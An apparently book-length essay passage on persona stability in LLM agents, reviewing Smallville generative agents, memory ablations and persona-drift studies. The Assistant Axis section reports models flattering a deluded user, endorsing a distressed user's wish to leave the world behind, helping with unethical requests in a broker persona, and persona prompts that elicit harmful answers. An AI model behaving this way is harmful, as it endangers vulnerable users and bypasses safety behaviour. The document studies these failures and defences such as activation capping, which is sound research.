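Many of the prompts open with a summary of the character. Eddy's name, age and traits are fixed text. The model writes the rest from retrieved memories, as three short passages about his core characteristics, his current occupation and his feelings about his recent progress, and the software refreshes these at intervals. So even the most stable part of Eddy is text, and some of it can change as the memory stream grows.

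The whole cycle comes down to three lines:

context = selection from (memory stream, current situation)

output = sample from P(text | context)

new memory stream = old memory stream + output

The second line is an ordinary model call, like the one that produced Maya's answer about her paper. The architecture adds the first and third lines. It also uses plain code to total importance scores and find walking routes, but for every judgement, plan or sentence of dialogue, it assembles some text and has the model continue it. The architecture shapes a character by conditioning, which means choosing the text on which the model's probabilities depend.

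Someone who accepts janus's account can agree with every line. In each call, a predictor continues a text about Eddy, and a short-lived Eddy appears in the continuation. Someone who accepts the HCI account can also agree, and can add that the lasting Eddy is the memory stream together with the rules for using it. If an engineer gave Eddy's software Klaus's stream, the same model would write Klaus at the next call. The two accounts differ over which thing to call "Eddy", and no experiment on a single call could settle that.

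Smallville's users can redirect a character with one sentence by speaking as its "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat the statement as a directive. When a user told John in this way that he would run against Sam Moore in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. The model also draws on its training to fill gaps in the context. Yuriko has a neighbour called Adam Smith, and in an interview she described him as the economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*. Her memories included his name, but the detail about the eighteenth-century book came from the model's training.

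### The interview test

Park and colleagues measured what each part contributes by interviewing the characters at the end of a two-day run. They asked 25 questions in five groups, covering self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Each character answered under four versions of the software, three of which blocked access to some or all of the memory stream. For a fifth set of answers, a paid crowdworker watched a replay of the character's life, looked through the stream and wrote in the character's voice.

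One hundred raters then each watched a replay of one character and could read its memory stream. For one question from each group, they ranked the five answers from most to least believable. The team converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, the system Xbox Live uses to rank players. It treats each ranking as the result of a match.

| Version | Observations | Plans | Reflections | Rating |
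|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | yes | yes | yes | 29.89 |
| No reflections | yes | yes | no | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | yes | no | no | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | human author | human author | human author | 22.95 |
| No memory, plans or reflections | no | no | no | 21.21 |

Every difference between two versions was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. If the team kept TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that the full architecture would win about 93% of comparisons with the version with no memory and about 69% of those with the version that lacked only reflections.

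The paper reports the gap between the full and memoryless versions as *d* = 8.16, "or eight standard deviations", which sounds far more dramatic. Researchers normally calculate *d* by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread among individuals, and they conventionally call 0.8 large. Here the divisor comes from TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more people take part. With four times as many raters, the uncertainty would roughly halve and *d* would roughly double, even if people judged the answers just as before. The ratings in the paper also do not quite reproduce 8.16. Dividing the gap of 8.68 by a typical uncertainty of 0.71 gives about 12, and dividing it by the combined uncertainty of the two ratings gives about 8.6.

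### What the raters were judging

Park and colleagues equate the memoryless version with earlier characters that worked from a prompt alone, which is hard on the earlier characters. The memory questions cover who somebody is or who is running for mayor, and the plan questions cover what the character will be doing at 6 pm. Most of the reflection questions are about a particular acquaintance, such as what to buy her for her birthday. The memoryless version had no access to any of these facts, so Abigail, an animator, denied knowing Rajiv, whom she had met. Only the questions about reactions, such as what to do about a burning breakfast, require no history. Read literally, the condition removed even the seed paragraph, because the software keeps it in the memory stream, whereas a SimReddit member always had a persona line in the prompt.

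The version with observations only scores 4.43 points higher than the memoryless version, which is about half of the total gap. This shows that a character with access to its history gives more believable answers about it. The experiment did not test whether the retrieval formula is a good way to provide that history, because no version received the same amount of text chosen by a simpler rule, such as taking the latest entries.

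The comparison for reflection is fairer. Both versions could use the same observations, and one also had conclusions the model had already drawn from them. Without reflections, Maria did not know what Wolfgang might like for his birthday despite many conversations with him, but with them she suggested books or software for composing music, since he was interested in mathematical composition. The result for planning is less clear because the team removed the parts in a fixed order, so no version had reflections without plans. The questions about plans also favour any version that can look up the answer.

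All four versions also had the same history. The team did not rerun the town for each version because the runs would have diverged, making comparison difficult. Park and colleagues reasonably call their estimates conservative, since a character without reflections would have lived a different two days. But the study did not test how such a character would have behaved. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that without reflection the agents' responses became repetitive within 48 simulated hours, although the ablation did not include a run without reflection.

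A believable answer can still be out of character. When the team asked Klaus what inspired him most, he mentioned his research, but also the intersection of local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature. These are odd interests for a sociologist who studies gentrification, and he seems to have picked up some of them from his neighbours. A rater might still find the answer lifelike, since real people pick up interests too. The test did not measure whether Klaus was still the character described in his opening paragraph.

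The crowdworkers' poor results are another reason to be careful with the rankings. They could read the whole memory stream, yet raters preferred the answers of a model given only observations. The workers may have made little effort. The team replaced four of their 25 sets of answers for failing a basic quality check, and it did not present the workers as expert writers. Raters may also have rewarded full, fluent answers, which language models produce easily.

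### Later tests of memory

*ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) measured identity more directly. The team started from a version of the 2023 design in Concordia, Google DeepMind's framework for simulated societies, and staged a mayoral election between two candidates, Alice and Bob. In the baseline, the model worked out each candidate's identity from retrieved memories at every step. A second version put the candidate's whole identity file, about 16 facts such as Alice's conservatism, into the prompt. A third looked up only the facts that seemed relevant. In each of seven simulated hours, the team asked the candidates 20 questions about themselves and scored how close their answers were in meaning to the correct ones.

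The baseline averaged between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the model, and its scores fell over time with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. By the seventh hour, looking up facts had raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.51 to 0.58 for Alice and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Bob. The baseline had started with the same identities in its memories, since the team had generated episodes from each candidate's life to fit the file, but it had trouble retrieving them once new experiences accumulated. The study was small, with only four runs per version, and the lookup version could consult its file during the quiz. Still, the results match the conditioning view, which predicts that a stored trait does little for the character unless it reaches the prompt in usable form.

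A larger comparison in *MemoryForge* kept the models fixed and varied only the persona text in the context. It used 200 personas and 10,000 questions, and two other models graded the answers from 1 to 5. With GPT-5.4-Mini, the invented life memories scored 4.61, against 4.35 for the best of five fixed descriptions. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the scores were 4.71 and 4.62.

Compared with a bare persona card, life memories gave characters much more distinctive voices but improved their consistency only modestly, partly because characters with just a one-paragraph card already scored well on consistency. GPT-5.4-Mini's score for speaking like the character rose from 2.27 to 4.26, while its score for staying consistent with the persona rose only from 4.32 to 4.55. Gemini's consistency score rose from 4.79 to 4.84. Characters with memories also did worse at staying civil when provoked.

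*MemoryForge* tested the parts of the memory by removing them. Without detailed scenes, characters' scores fell most for speech, choice of action and explanation of their choices. Summaries of whole periods of life mattered especially for consistency. The paper also tried different pairings of the model that wrote the memories with the model that played the character. The model that played the character accounted for most of the variation in scores, so a character may come across quite differently on a new model even with its memories intact.

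Long-term memory added little in *ACTOR* (2026), a study of characters from literature. The study included an anonymous setting to keep models from relying on what they already knew about famous characters. With the current scene always in the context, removing either the character's profile or the recent memories lowered the accuracy of all three models. Removing long-term memory changed the accuracy of the two Qwen models by at most half a percentage point and slightly improved that of the Llama model. *ACTOR* suggests that the profile already contained much of the same information.

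*Staying In Character* (2026) reports the opposite result for a system with separate layers for episodes, facts and personality. The full system averaged 4.70 for character portrayal, and removing any one layer cut the average to between 3.35 and 3.41. The system also tracks which facts each character is in a position to know. Without the episode layer, characters recalled more but were worse at declining questions they should not have been able to answer. Without the fact layer, they recalled far less and refused more. Giving the model more text cannot easily keep a character ignorant of secrets, because that requires software to keep some information out of the context.

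### Does reflection earn its place?

It is hard to tell whether a reflection has captured anything about an invented character, because the character has no correct answers beyond its own record. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 188 real people instead. A model was given the first part of an interview and predicted the person's answer to a later question. Another model scored how well the prediction matched the real answer, from 0 to 1.

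The team had a model condense each person's earlier remarks into about 100 words, once as concrete facts and once as general traits. The facts scored 0.264 and the traits 0.248. Generating three answers from the facts and merging them into one took extra model calls and lowered the score by 0.012. A single call with the person's unedited words scored 0.025 higher than the condensed facts.

The unedited record was about three times as long, so Qin and colleagues also compared texts of equal length. On 500 new people, sentences chosen for their overlap with the question beat the condensed memory by 0.013. Keeping the most recent sentences also beat it, and the team could not detect a difference between the two selection methods. These effects are small and the scores come from a model, but they all count against rewriting. A summary has to be written before anyone knows the question, so it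 may leave out a detail needed to answer it.

Reflections can also be wrong. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied agents that attempt a task, write notes on why they failed and read the notes before trying again. The agents got stuck on 16 simulated household tasks, for which they wrote 121 reflections. None mentioned the object the task was about, even though every attempt began with the correct instructions. When the team replaced free-form reflection with facts that a program extracted from the record, the notes mentioned the right object 86% of the time, but the agents solved only three of the 16 tasks. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) likewise concludes, based on a simulated science environment, that more reflection is not automatically better and that memory helps only under some conditions.

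These agents were solving tasks rather than playing characters, but Klaus's reflections are likewise written by the model, stored, and later put back into its prompt. A person can trace an insight through its pointers to the supporting memories, but the 2023 design has no step that checks whether the insight is true. Park and colleagues warned that a carefully crafted conversation could convince a character of an event that never happened.

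### Stronger models and longer contexts

Much stronger models still benefit from a rich record of a character, but processing that record first now helps less when the whole record fits into the context. Some of the best evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes several of the architecture's designers. The team interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a model answer survey questions as each person would. Their first analysis used GPT-4o and added "expert reflections", notes that the model had written about the interview. A 2026 revision puts the whole transcript into a single prompt to Claude Opus 5.5 with "no other scaffolding".

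On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched 69.4% of people's answers when given their interviews. When the frontier model was instead given a short paragraph that each person had written about themselves, it matched 59.7%, hardly better than the 59.3% from always giving the sample's most common answer. The participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later.

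The reflections mattered much less than the interview. For 50 of the participants, GPT-4o matched 66% of answers without the reflections, compared with 67% in the first analysis, which included them. The two runs used different versions of GPT-4o, so the comparison is rough. With the same prompt, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol added five points. Scores were also fairly robust to compressing the interview. Agents given bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%, and those given transcripts with 80% of the material removed at random scored 67.1%.

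However, an interview is an easier case than a life in Smallville, because participants spoke only about 6,500 words on average, which a current model can read at once, and the record did not grow during the simulation. Answering a survey question is also different from behaving like someone, and the interviews did not improve predictions of what people would choose in economic games with real money at stake. The AI interviewer, which ran on GPT-4o and had to keep up a two-hour conversation, did use a variant of the 2023 design. Its prompts combined running notes about the participant with the latest 5,000 characters of the transcript.

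For longer histories, the results depend on the task. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared a system that stores facts extracted from a user's history with models that read the entire history. GPT-5-mini with the full history recalled more than the memory system on most tests, which is unsurprising because the memory system had cut an average of 101,601 tokens to 2,909. On a test of tracking a user's preferences and habits, the memory system scored 62.5%, narrowly ahead of GPT-OSS-120B with the full history. The memory system also became cheaper after about ten interactions, because a model with the full history has to process all of it every time.

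Agents still do worse on some tasks without an active memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* cites a benchmark, MemoryArena, in which tasks in later sessions depend on earlier ones. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents that relied on a long context alone completed roughly 45%. None of these studies repeats the 2023 interviews with a current model, so how much reflection contributes to a character like Klaus today is unknown. Memory designs have also changed since then. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces the notes files of modern coding agents to the principle that an agent manages its own memory, whereas fixed software saved and retrieved the memories of Smallville's characters.

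## Experiments on persona drift in conversation

Developers usually define a chatbot's character in a system prompt, a set of instructions at the top of the context. As the conversation grows, those instructions make up a smaller share of the text, perhaps a hundredth after an hour. For characters built on the 2023 design, the short description in their prompts provides more regular reinforcement and, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, anchors their behaviour.

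Persona drift occurs when a character's observable behaviour moves away from its assigned or default persona during use. The main experiments use ordinary chats, in which the persona description is renewed only if the experimenters step in.

### What each account predicts

Proponents of the two accounts said little about drift, beyond janus's remark that characters are ephemeral and Park and colleagues' claim that memory keeps them coherent for longer. Anything more specific is an inference from one account or the other.

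If the context selects the character, new text should gradually outweigh the opening description, just as sampling the single word "badly" made a gloomy Maya much more probable. The subject of the new text should determine how the character changes, so a conversation about grief should change it differently from one about spreadsheets. Restoring the original context should reverse the change.

That last prediction follows partly from logic. If no memory is stored outside the context, deleting the whole conversation restores the original context, so it must bring back the original character. Experiments can only show how much a partial restoration achieves, such as repeating the description without deleting the conversation.

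If the memory architecture builds the character, drift should come from memories that are missing or that the software retrieves badly. An engineer should be able to trace the drift to particular records. The drift should also persist after a restart, because the software reloads the same store. The mayoral candidates in *ID-RAG* fit the first prediction, because their identities became harder to retrieve.

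The two sets of predictions are compatible. A failed retrieval is one way for the wrong text to reach the context.

### Drift and development

A lifelike character should change for reasons, as people do, so a change counts as development when the character's experiences would give such a person a reason for it. Suppose that Klaus, the Smallville sociologist, quarrels with his supervisor, spends a week with the musicians next door and loses interest in gentrification. A measure of distance from his opening paragraph would record a large change, but a reader of his story might find it natural. If he lost interest after a week of productive research, the measure would record the same distance, but the change would look like a fault.

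A memory store makes this easier to check. In Park and colleagues' design, a reader could follow the pointers from Klaus's reflections to look for the quarrel behind his change of heart. The pointers alone are not proof, because a bad inference can look well supported once later reflections cite it.

In an ordinary chat, the transcript is the only record of what has happened to the character, so it can be hard to tell whether a change is drift or a reasonable response to the conversation. Some experimenters avoid this problem by choosing traits that a short conversation gives no reason to change, such as speaking French or having a diagnosed condition. Others measure answers about values and worries, which might reasonably change.

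### Eight rounds in 2024

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues measured drift in chatbots that are now several generations old, chiefly the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to always reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy.

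At each of eight rounds, the team copied the conversation and replaced the partner's latest message with a test question, or probe. The French speaker might be asked what to do in London as a tourist, and a program would calculate the probability that its answer was in French. The team wrote 100 system prompts, covering characters, languages, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers. A program scored every answer from 0 to 1.

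Across 200 conversations between randomly paired prompts, Llama 2 followed its own instructions significantly less within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, although its context contained only the messages the partner wrote under them, never the instructions themselves. We would expect this on the context account, because a few rounds of joyful text make joyful text more likely.

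Li and colleagues suggested that personas drift because the model pays less attention to its system prompt as the conversation goes on. For every new token, each of the network's attention heads gives each token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share on the system prompt measures how strongly that head draws on the instructions. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In the head the team plotted, from a smaller Llama 2 model, the share instead stayed nearly flat within each of the chatbot's replies and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The team also proved, for a simplified network, that the model's own text stays close to the directions its prompt has set, whereas a partner's text can bring in new ones.

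They then tried to reverse the loss by raising the prompt's share of attention, π, to the power *k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinking the other weights to match. If π is 0.04 and *k* is 0.5, the prompt's share rises to 0.2. This made the chatbot follow its instructions better but made it less accurate on a test of general knowledge. When both methods reduced accuracy equally, this one worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages, except late in the conversation, when repetition worked better.

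This method's success does not prove that fading attention caused the drift. Giving an instruction more weight should improve compliance regardless of why compliance fell, and Li and colleagues present attention decay as a hypothesis.

### Drift from a character that nobody described

Fading attention to a system prompt cannot explain drift in a conversation without one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied drift from the default character, the Assistant, in such conversations with three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

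To measure how far a model had moved from the default Assistant, the team used activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute as they process each token. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. They asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and a judge model removed answers that did not express the role. They then averaged the middle layer's activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for the role. They used the same questions, with neutral system prompts or none, to get a vector for the default Assistant.

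The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

*v* = average for the default Assistant − average for the roles

Projecting the activations of a new answer onto *v* gives a number that is high when the answer resembles the Assistant's and low when it resembles the other characters'. The team also calculated the directions along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the latter end. This direction was closely aligned with *v*.

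Changing a model's position on the axis changed the character it wrote. When prompted to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen named its developer, Alibaba. When the team pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Other language models played the users. The team invented five users for each of four subjects and gave each user 20 topics, making 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. In coding and writing conversations, the tested models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's range. They moved much further when users worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness. All three showed this pattern, regardless of whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user.

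The subject of a conversation therefore affects drift, as the context account implies. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept a model near the Assistant persona. It drifted away after users disclosed vulnerable feelings, asked for writing in a particular voice, or demanded to know what being an AI was like.

In a statistical analysis of 15,000 user messages from each model's conversations, the meaning of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. So a model's position depended mainly on what the user had just written, and much less on where the model had been before. This suggests that the shifts are more abrupt than the word "drift" implies. The earlier conversation still has some influence, because it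 affects what the user writes next.

In one conversation, Qwen also moved back toward the Assistant end. The first message told it to play a broker of inside information, and its answers began far from that end. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away. Requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, brought it back. It had consistently helped with earlier unethical requests, but it eventually refused one about fake passports in half of the runs.

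This case is hard to explain if the context alone determines the character. The instruction to play a broker stayed in the context throughout, and no message described the Assistant, yet ordinary questions restored the Assistant. The context could evoke that character, but most of what defines it must have come from the weights.

### Limiting the movement

Moving away from the Assistant does not always lead to harm. Lu and colleagues had a model answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

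The team also tested *activation capping*, which sets a floor under the model's position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation vector, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is its position on the axis when *v* has length 1, and τ is the floor. If the position is 2 and the floor is 5, the formula adds 3*v* to *h*, which raises the position to 5. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. The team set the floor near the Assistant's average position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

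Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so at least a quarter would still succeed with capping.

That figure comes from deliberate attacks. For gradual drift, the evidence is a few replayed conversations. In one, a user grew convinced they were uncovering a new kind of machine mind, and Qwen dismissed their family's concern and called them a pioneer. With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The team reused the original user messages,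 so the simulated users could not respond to the better answers.

### When both speakers are models

A simulated user has tendencies of its own, and Lu and colleagues checked for their effect by changing the model that played the user. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied how one model influences another. They staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent in favour and the other against. The two agents ran on the same model in some debates and on different models in others.

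They compared replies using text embeddings, the kind of vectors that Smallville's software used to find relevant memories. Replies about the same topic resemble each other, so they subtracted each topic's average vector. When a model debated itself, its conversations started near those of other models and ended in a separate region. Measured in squared distance, the gap between each model's final replies and the nearest other model's was 1.5 to 4 times the typical spread among its own. The models still separated when the team assigned no sides and only told both agents to discuss the topic.

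All the models had the same topics, openings and instructions, so these differences must come from the models. They are the kind of shared habit that janus's comparison with physics leaves out. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols in more than 90% of conversations.

When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the gap between them, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual region, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the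 conversation. Most replies also moved far in directions other than towards the partner, so the result was more than a blend of the two models.

A model talking to another model can also lose track of which speaker it is. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, call this echoing. They simulated conversations between a model playing a client with an invented persona and a second model that responded. In one, the client said it felt overwhelmed by financial planning, and the responder suggested starting with some goals. In its next message, the client asked the responder whether it had thought about making a budget, and later it offered the responder emotional support.

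Luo and Laban's remedy changes only the labels. Chat models are trained on conversations between a "user" and an "assistant", but when two models share one transcript, a label that is right for one speaker can be wrong for the other. Their software stores who wrote each message in neutral form, and before each turn it relabels the history from the next speaker's point of view, as "self" and "partner". Human readers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations that used the standard transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none that used the relabelled one, for any of the nine pairs.

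The persona and the form of the conversation stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the way software presents the history can change the character. It is also a success for engineers who build software around models, and it works by changing what the model reads. Luo and Laban offer two further explanations for echoing: post-training makes models less likely to stay in the role of someone who needs help, and each model reinforces the other's slips. Their experiment does not separate these from the effect of the labels.

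Relabelling had a smaller effect on ordinary drift. In 150 conversations per model, the team asked the client about its values, how it coped with stress and what motivated it, then compared the embeddings of its answers with those of the answers it gave before the conversation. The relabelled history reduced drift on all three questions for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, but DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable improvement. Some of this drift may be character development, since a worried client who has just received useful advice might well describe their way of coping differently.

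### When reminders work

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of restored context. Its characters were students with frequent or occasional symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), telling a friend about their day at school. The team ran 1,200 conversations using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's.

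After every four turns, all four models rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms from an established questionnaire, without seeing the persona. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54. In some conversations, the software then added a message to the student's context that either repeated the whole persona description or just told the model to remember its persona and continue accordingly. The software added these messages either on a fixed schedule of three or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

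In a further condition, another model compared the student's current ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had faded. The last column below shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second set of ratings, when the messages could first have an effect.

| Message added | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
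| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Drift is therefore still a problem with recent models, at least for this kind of character. Every method slowed it without stopping it. The short reminder helped the students with frequent symptoms, but for those with occasional symptoms it was not reliably better than doing nothing. The full description helped both groups.

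Waiting for drift before intervening had no consistent advantage, and it meant letting some drift happen first. It also did not save messages, because the scores crossed the threshold so often that the software typically sent four or five short reminders instead of three.

The software deleted each message after a single reply, and the effect was short-lived. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by an average of 0.55 points over the four turns after a short reminder and rose by 0.82 after a full description. Over stretches without a message, they fell by about 5 points. The comparison is rough because those stretches include the steep drop at the start of the conversation, before the first message. Still, the student seems to have kept to the persona mostly when its description had recently appeared. The replies written with the help of the messages stayed in the transcript but apparently did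 little to keep the student in character afterwards.

The specific instructions had the largest effect, but the comparison unfairly favored them because they told the model which symptoms to show more of, and the judges then scored those same symptoms. The condition also combined several elements, including recent ratings, a second model and a message fitted to the conversation, and Leins and colleagues did not test them separately.

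A falling score may also exaggerate the loss of character. A real student with ADHD might mention a forgotten assignment early on and then spend ten minutes on a funny story about a classmate. The ratings would fall even though the student had not changed. The study had no human conversations for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the untreated group's 20-point drop a real student would also show.

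### Four measures of one character

A probe measures how a model answers direct questions about a trait. Judge models can instead rate what a character does without being asked, as they did for the students. The two measures can disagree because a direct question puts the trait back into the context. Leins and colleagues report that in their group's earlier studies, models kept answering direct questions in character while the same traits faded from their spontaneous conversation. A probe can therefore miss drift that a conversation partner would notice.

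Embeddings measure how similar two passages are, without regard to which differences matter. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the embeddings of replies by Grok agents on opposite sides became similar, although the positions the agents reported on a questionnaire stayed far apart. Embeddings might likewise change little when a character reverses a belief but keeps its tone and vocabulary. A character could also appear to have drifted when it had only rephrased a belief.

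Unlike embeddings, judge models can test for a defined behaviour, such as a client starting to act as the adviser, but they also make mistakes. The judge found echoing in 3% to 24% of *SPASM*'s relabelled conversations, where human readers found none. With the standard transcript, it more often missed cases that people had spotted. Agreement among judges does not show that their ratings are accurate. The four models in the ADHD study agreed closely, but the team did not check their ratings against human ones, and the same four models had played the students.

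Activations show changes inside the network that may not be obvious in the text. But the measurement depends on the chosen direction, and the Assistant Axis measures only how closely a model resembles the Assistant. It does not distinguish an angel persona from a demon persona, and a model could become rude or careless without moving far along it. Measuring activations also requires access to the model's internals, so Lu and colleagues could not include the leading commercial models. They did not test any model in reasoning mode either.

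### What the chats leave open

These experiments support the prediction that new text changes a character and that the subject of the text affects the direction of the change. They partly support the prediction about restored context, since reminders slow the change but don't undo it. They count against the simplest version of the context account, in which a model has no character except what the text supplies, because models given the same instructions settle into different habits and the Assistant can return without anybody describing it.

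The predictions about memory remain mostly untested, because none of these characters had a long-term store. *SPASM* keeps a record outside the model but gives the model the whole conversation at every turn, so retrieval cannot fail. The monitor in the ADHD study comes closer to a memory architecture, since it compares the character's present behaviour with a saved target. But its instructions disappear after one reply, and nothing accumulates from one day to the next.

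To test whether drift comes from stored memories or the recent conversation, experimenters could make two copies of a character that has a memory store and has already drifted. In one copy, they would clear the recent conversation and keep the store. In the other, they would keep the conversation and return the store to its original state. If the change survived only in the first copy, the stored memories would be responsible, and an engineer could start looking for the records that caused it. If it survived only in the second, the recent text would be enough to explain it. If it survived in both, either the store or the conversation would be enough to reproduce it.

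## Observations of agents that run for hours or days

Unlike the characters in those chats, who began with no memories and kept none, Smallville's characters began with a few and added to them all day. Park and colleagues ran 25 of them for two game days without intervening, which took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. At the start, only Isabella, who works at the café, knew about her plan for a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor.

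By the end, 13 characters knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The team interviewed every character, and whenever one claimed to know, the team searched its memory stream and found the conversation in which it had heard the news. The number of pairs who knew each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out of a possible 300. Only six of 453 answers about other characters had no basis in memory.

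Isabella spent the day before the party inviting guests, gathering materials and finding people to help decorate. Twelve characters received an invitation and five came. Three of the other seven gave reasons for not coming, including Rajiv, a painter who had a show to prepare. The remaining four expressed interest when the team asked them, but had not planned to attend that day. They had heard about the party, so the failure came somewhere between remembering it and planning for it.

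Other failures began with retrieval. Rajiv told the interviewer he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. The software retrieved Tom's memory of agreeing to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but not his memory of hearing about the party, so he was sure he needed to have the discussion there but unsure whether the party was happening. Isabella knew that Sam was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, although she and Sam had never discussed one.

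Some of the characters' habits also changed as their memories grew. At first many of them had lunch at the café. Once some had learned about a nearby bar, they went there for lunch instead, although the team had meant the bar as a place to meet later in the day.

### Isabella's borrowed interests

While Isabella was planning her party, other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading, a professional networking event and many other ideas. These did not match her interests, but she rarely said no. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it and had been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community. This counts as persona drift, and it happened while the memory architecture was working more or less as designed.

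Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, had made all the characters too polite and cooperative. Mei, for example, often greeted her husband formally, asked about his day and ended by telling him it had been good talking to him. They called these "possible effects", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports, since they didn't run a second town on a different model.

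Cooperativeness would explain why Isabella accepted each idea, but it does not explain as well why the interest lasted. The memory stream is a good candidate for explaining that, because it would have kept both the suggestion and her polite reply. A question about literature would bring those records into the context. The software could also use them in its summary of her, so a polite reply one day could lead it to describe her as interested in literature the next.

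The question may also have contributed, since asking whether somebody likes English literature invites a yes, and an agreeable model might say yes even without relevant memories. There may also have been no error, since a host who spends two days hearing about Shakespeare might reasonably take an interest.

An experimenter could separate some of these explanations with matched controls, which are copies that differ in only one respect. Deleting the suggestions from a copy of Isabella's memory stream and repeating the question would show whether her answer depended on them. Asking about a subject that nobody had raised, such as astronomy, would show how readily she agrees to anything. Running the town on a less agreeable model would test the team's own explanation. The single run shows that Isabella's interest followed the suggestions, but not what she would have said without them.

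### Drift in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied controls of this kind to coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands for hours at a time. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions, 32 from Anthropic's Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI. The longest contained 2,484 user messages. When a session outgrows the context, the agent's software replaces the record with a shorter summary so that work can continue. This is called compaction, and it happened 169 times in the donated sessions.

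To measure drift without disturbing a session, the team copied the conversation at a chosen point, told the model to set the coding aside, asked it one question and discarded the copy. The main questions included which programming language was its favourite and whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for simply stating a preference, to 3, for disclaiming personal preferences as a typical assistant would.

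For the control, the team replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and number of turns. They defined drift as the score after filler minus the score after the real session, which removes any effect of length alone. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it didn't have favourites in the way humans do. After part of a real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

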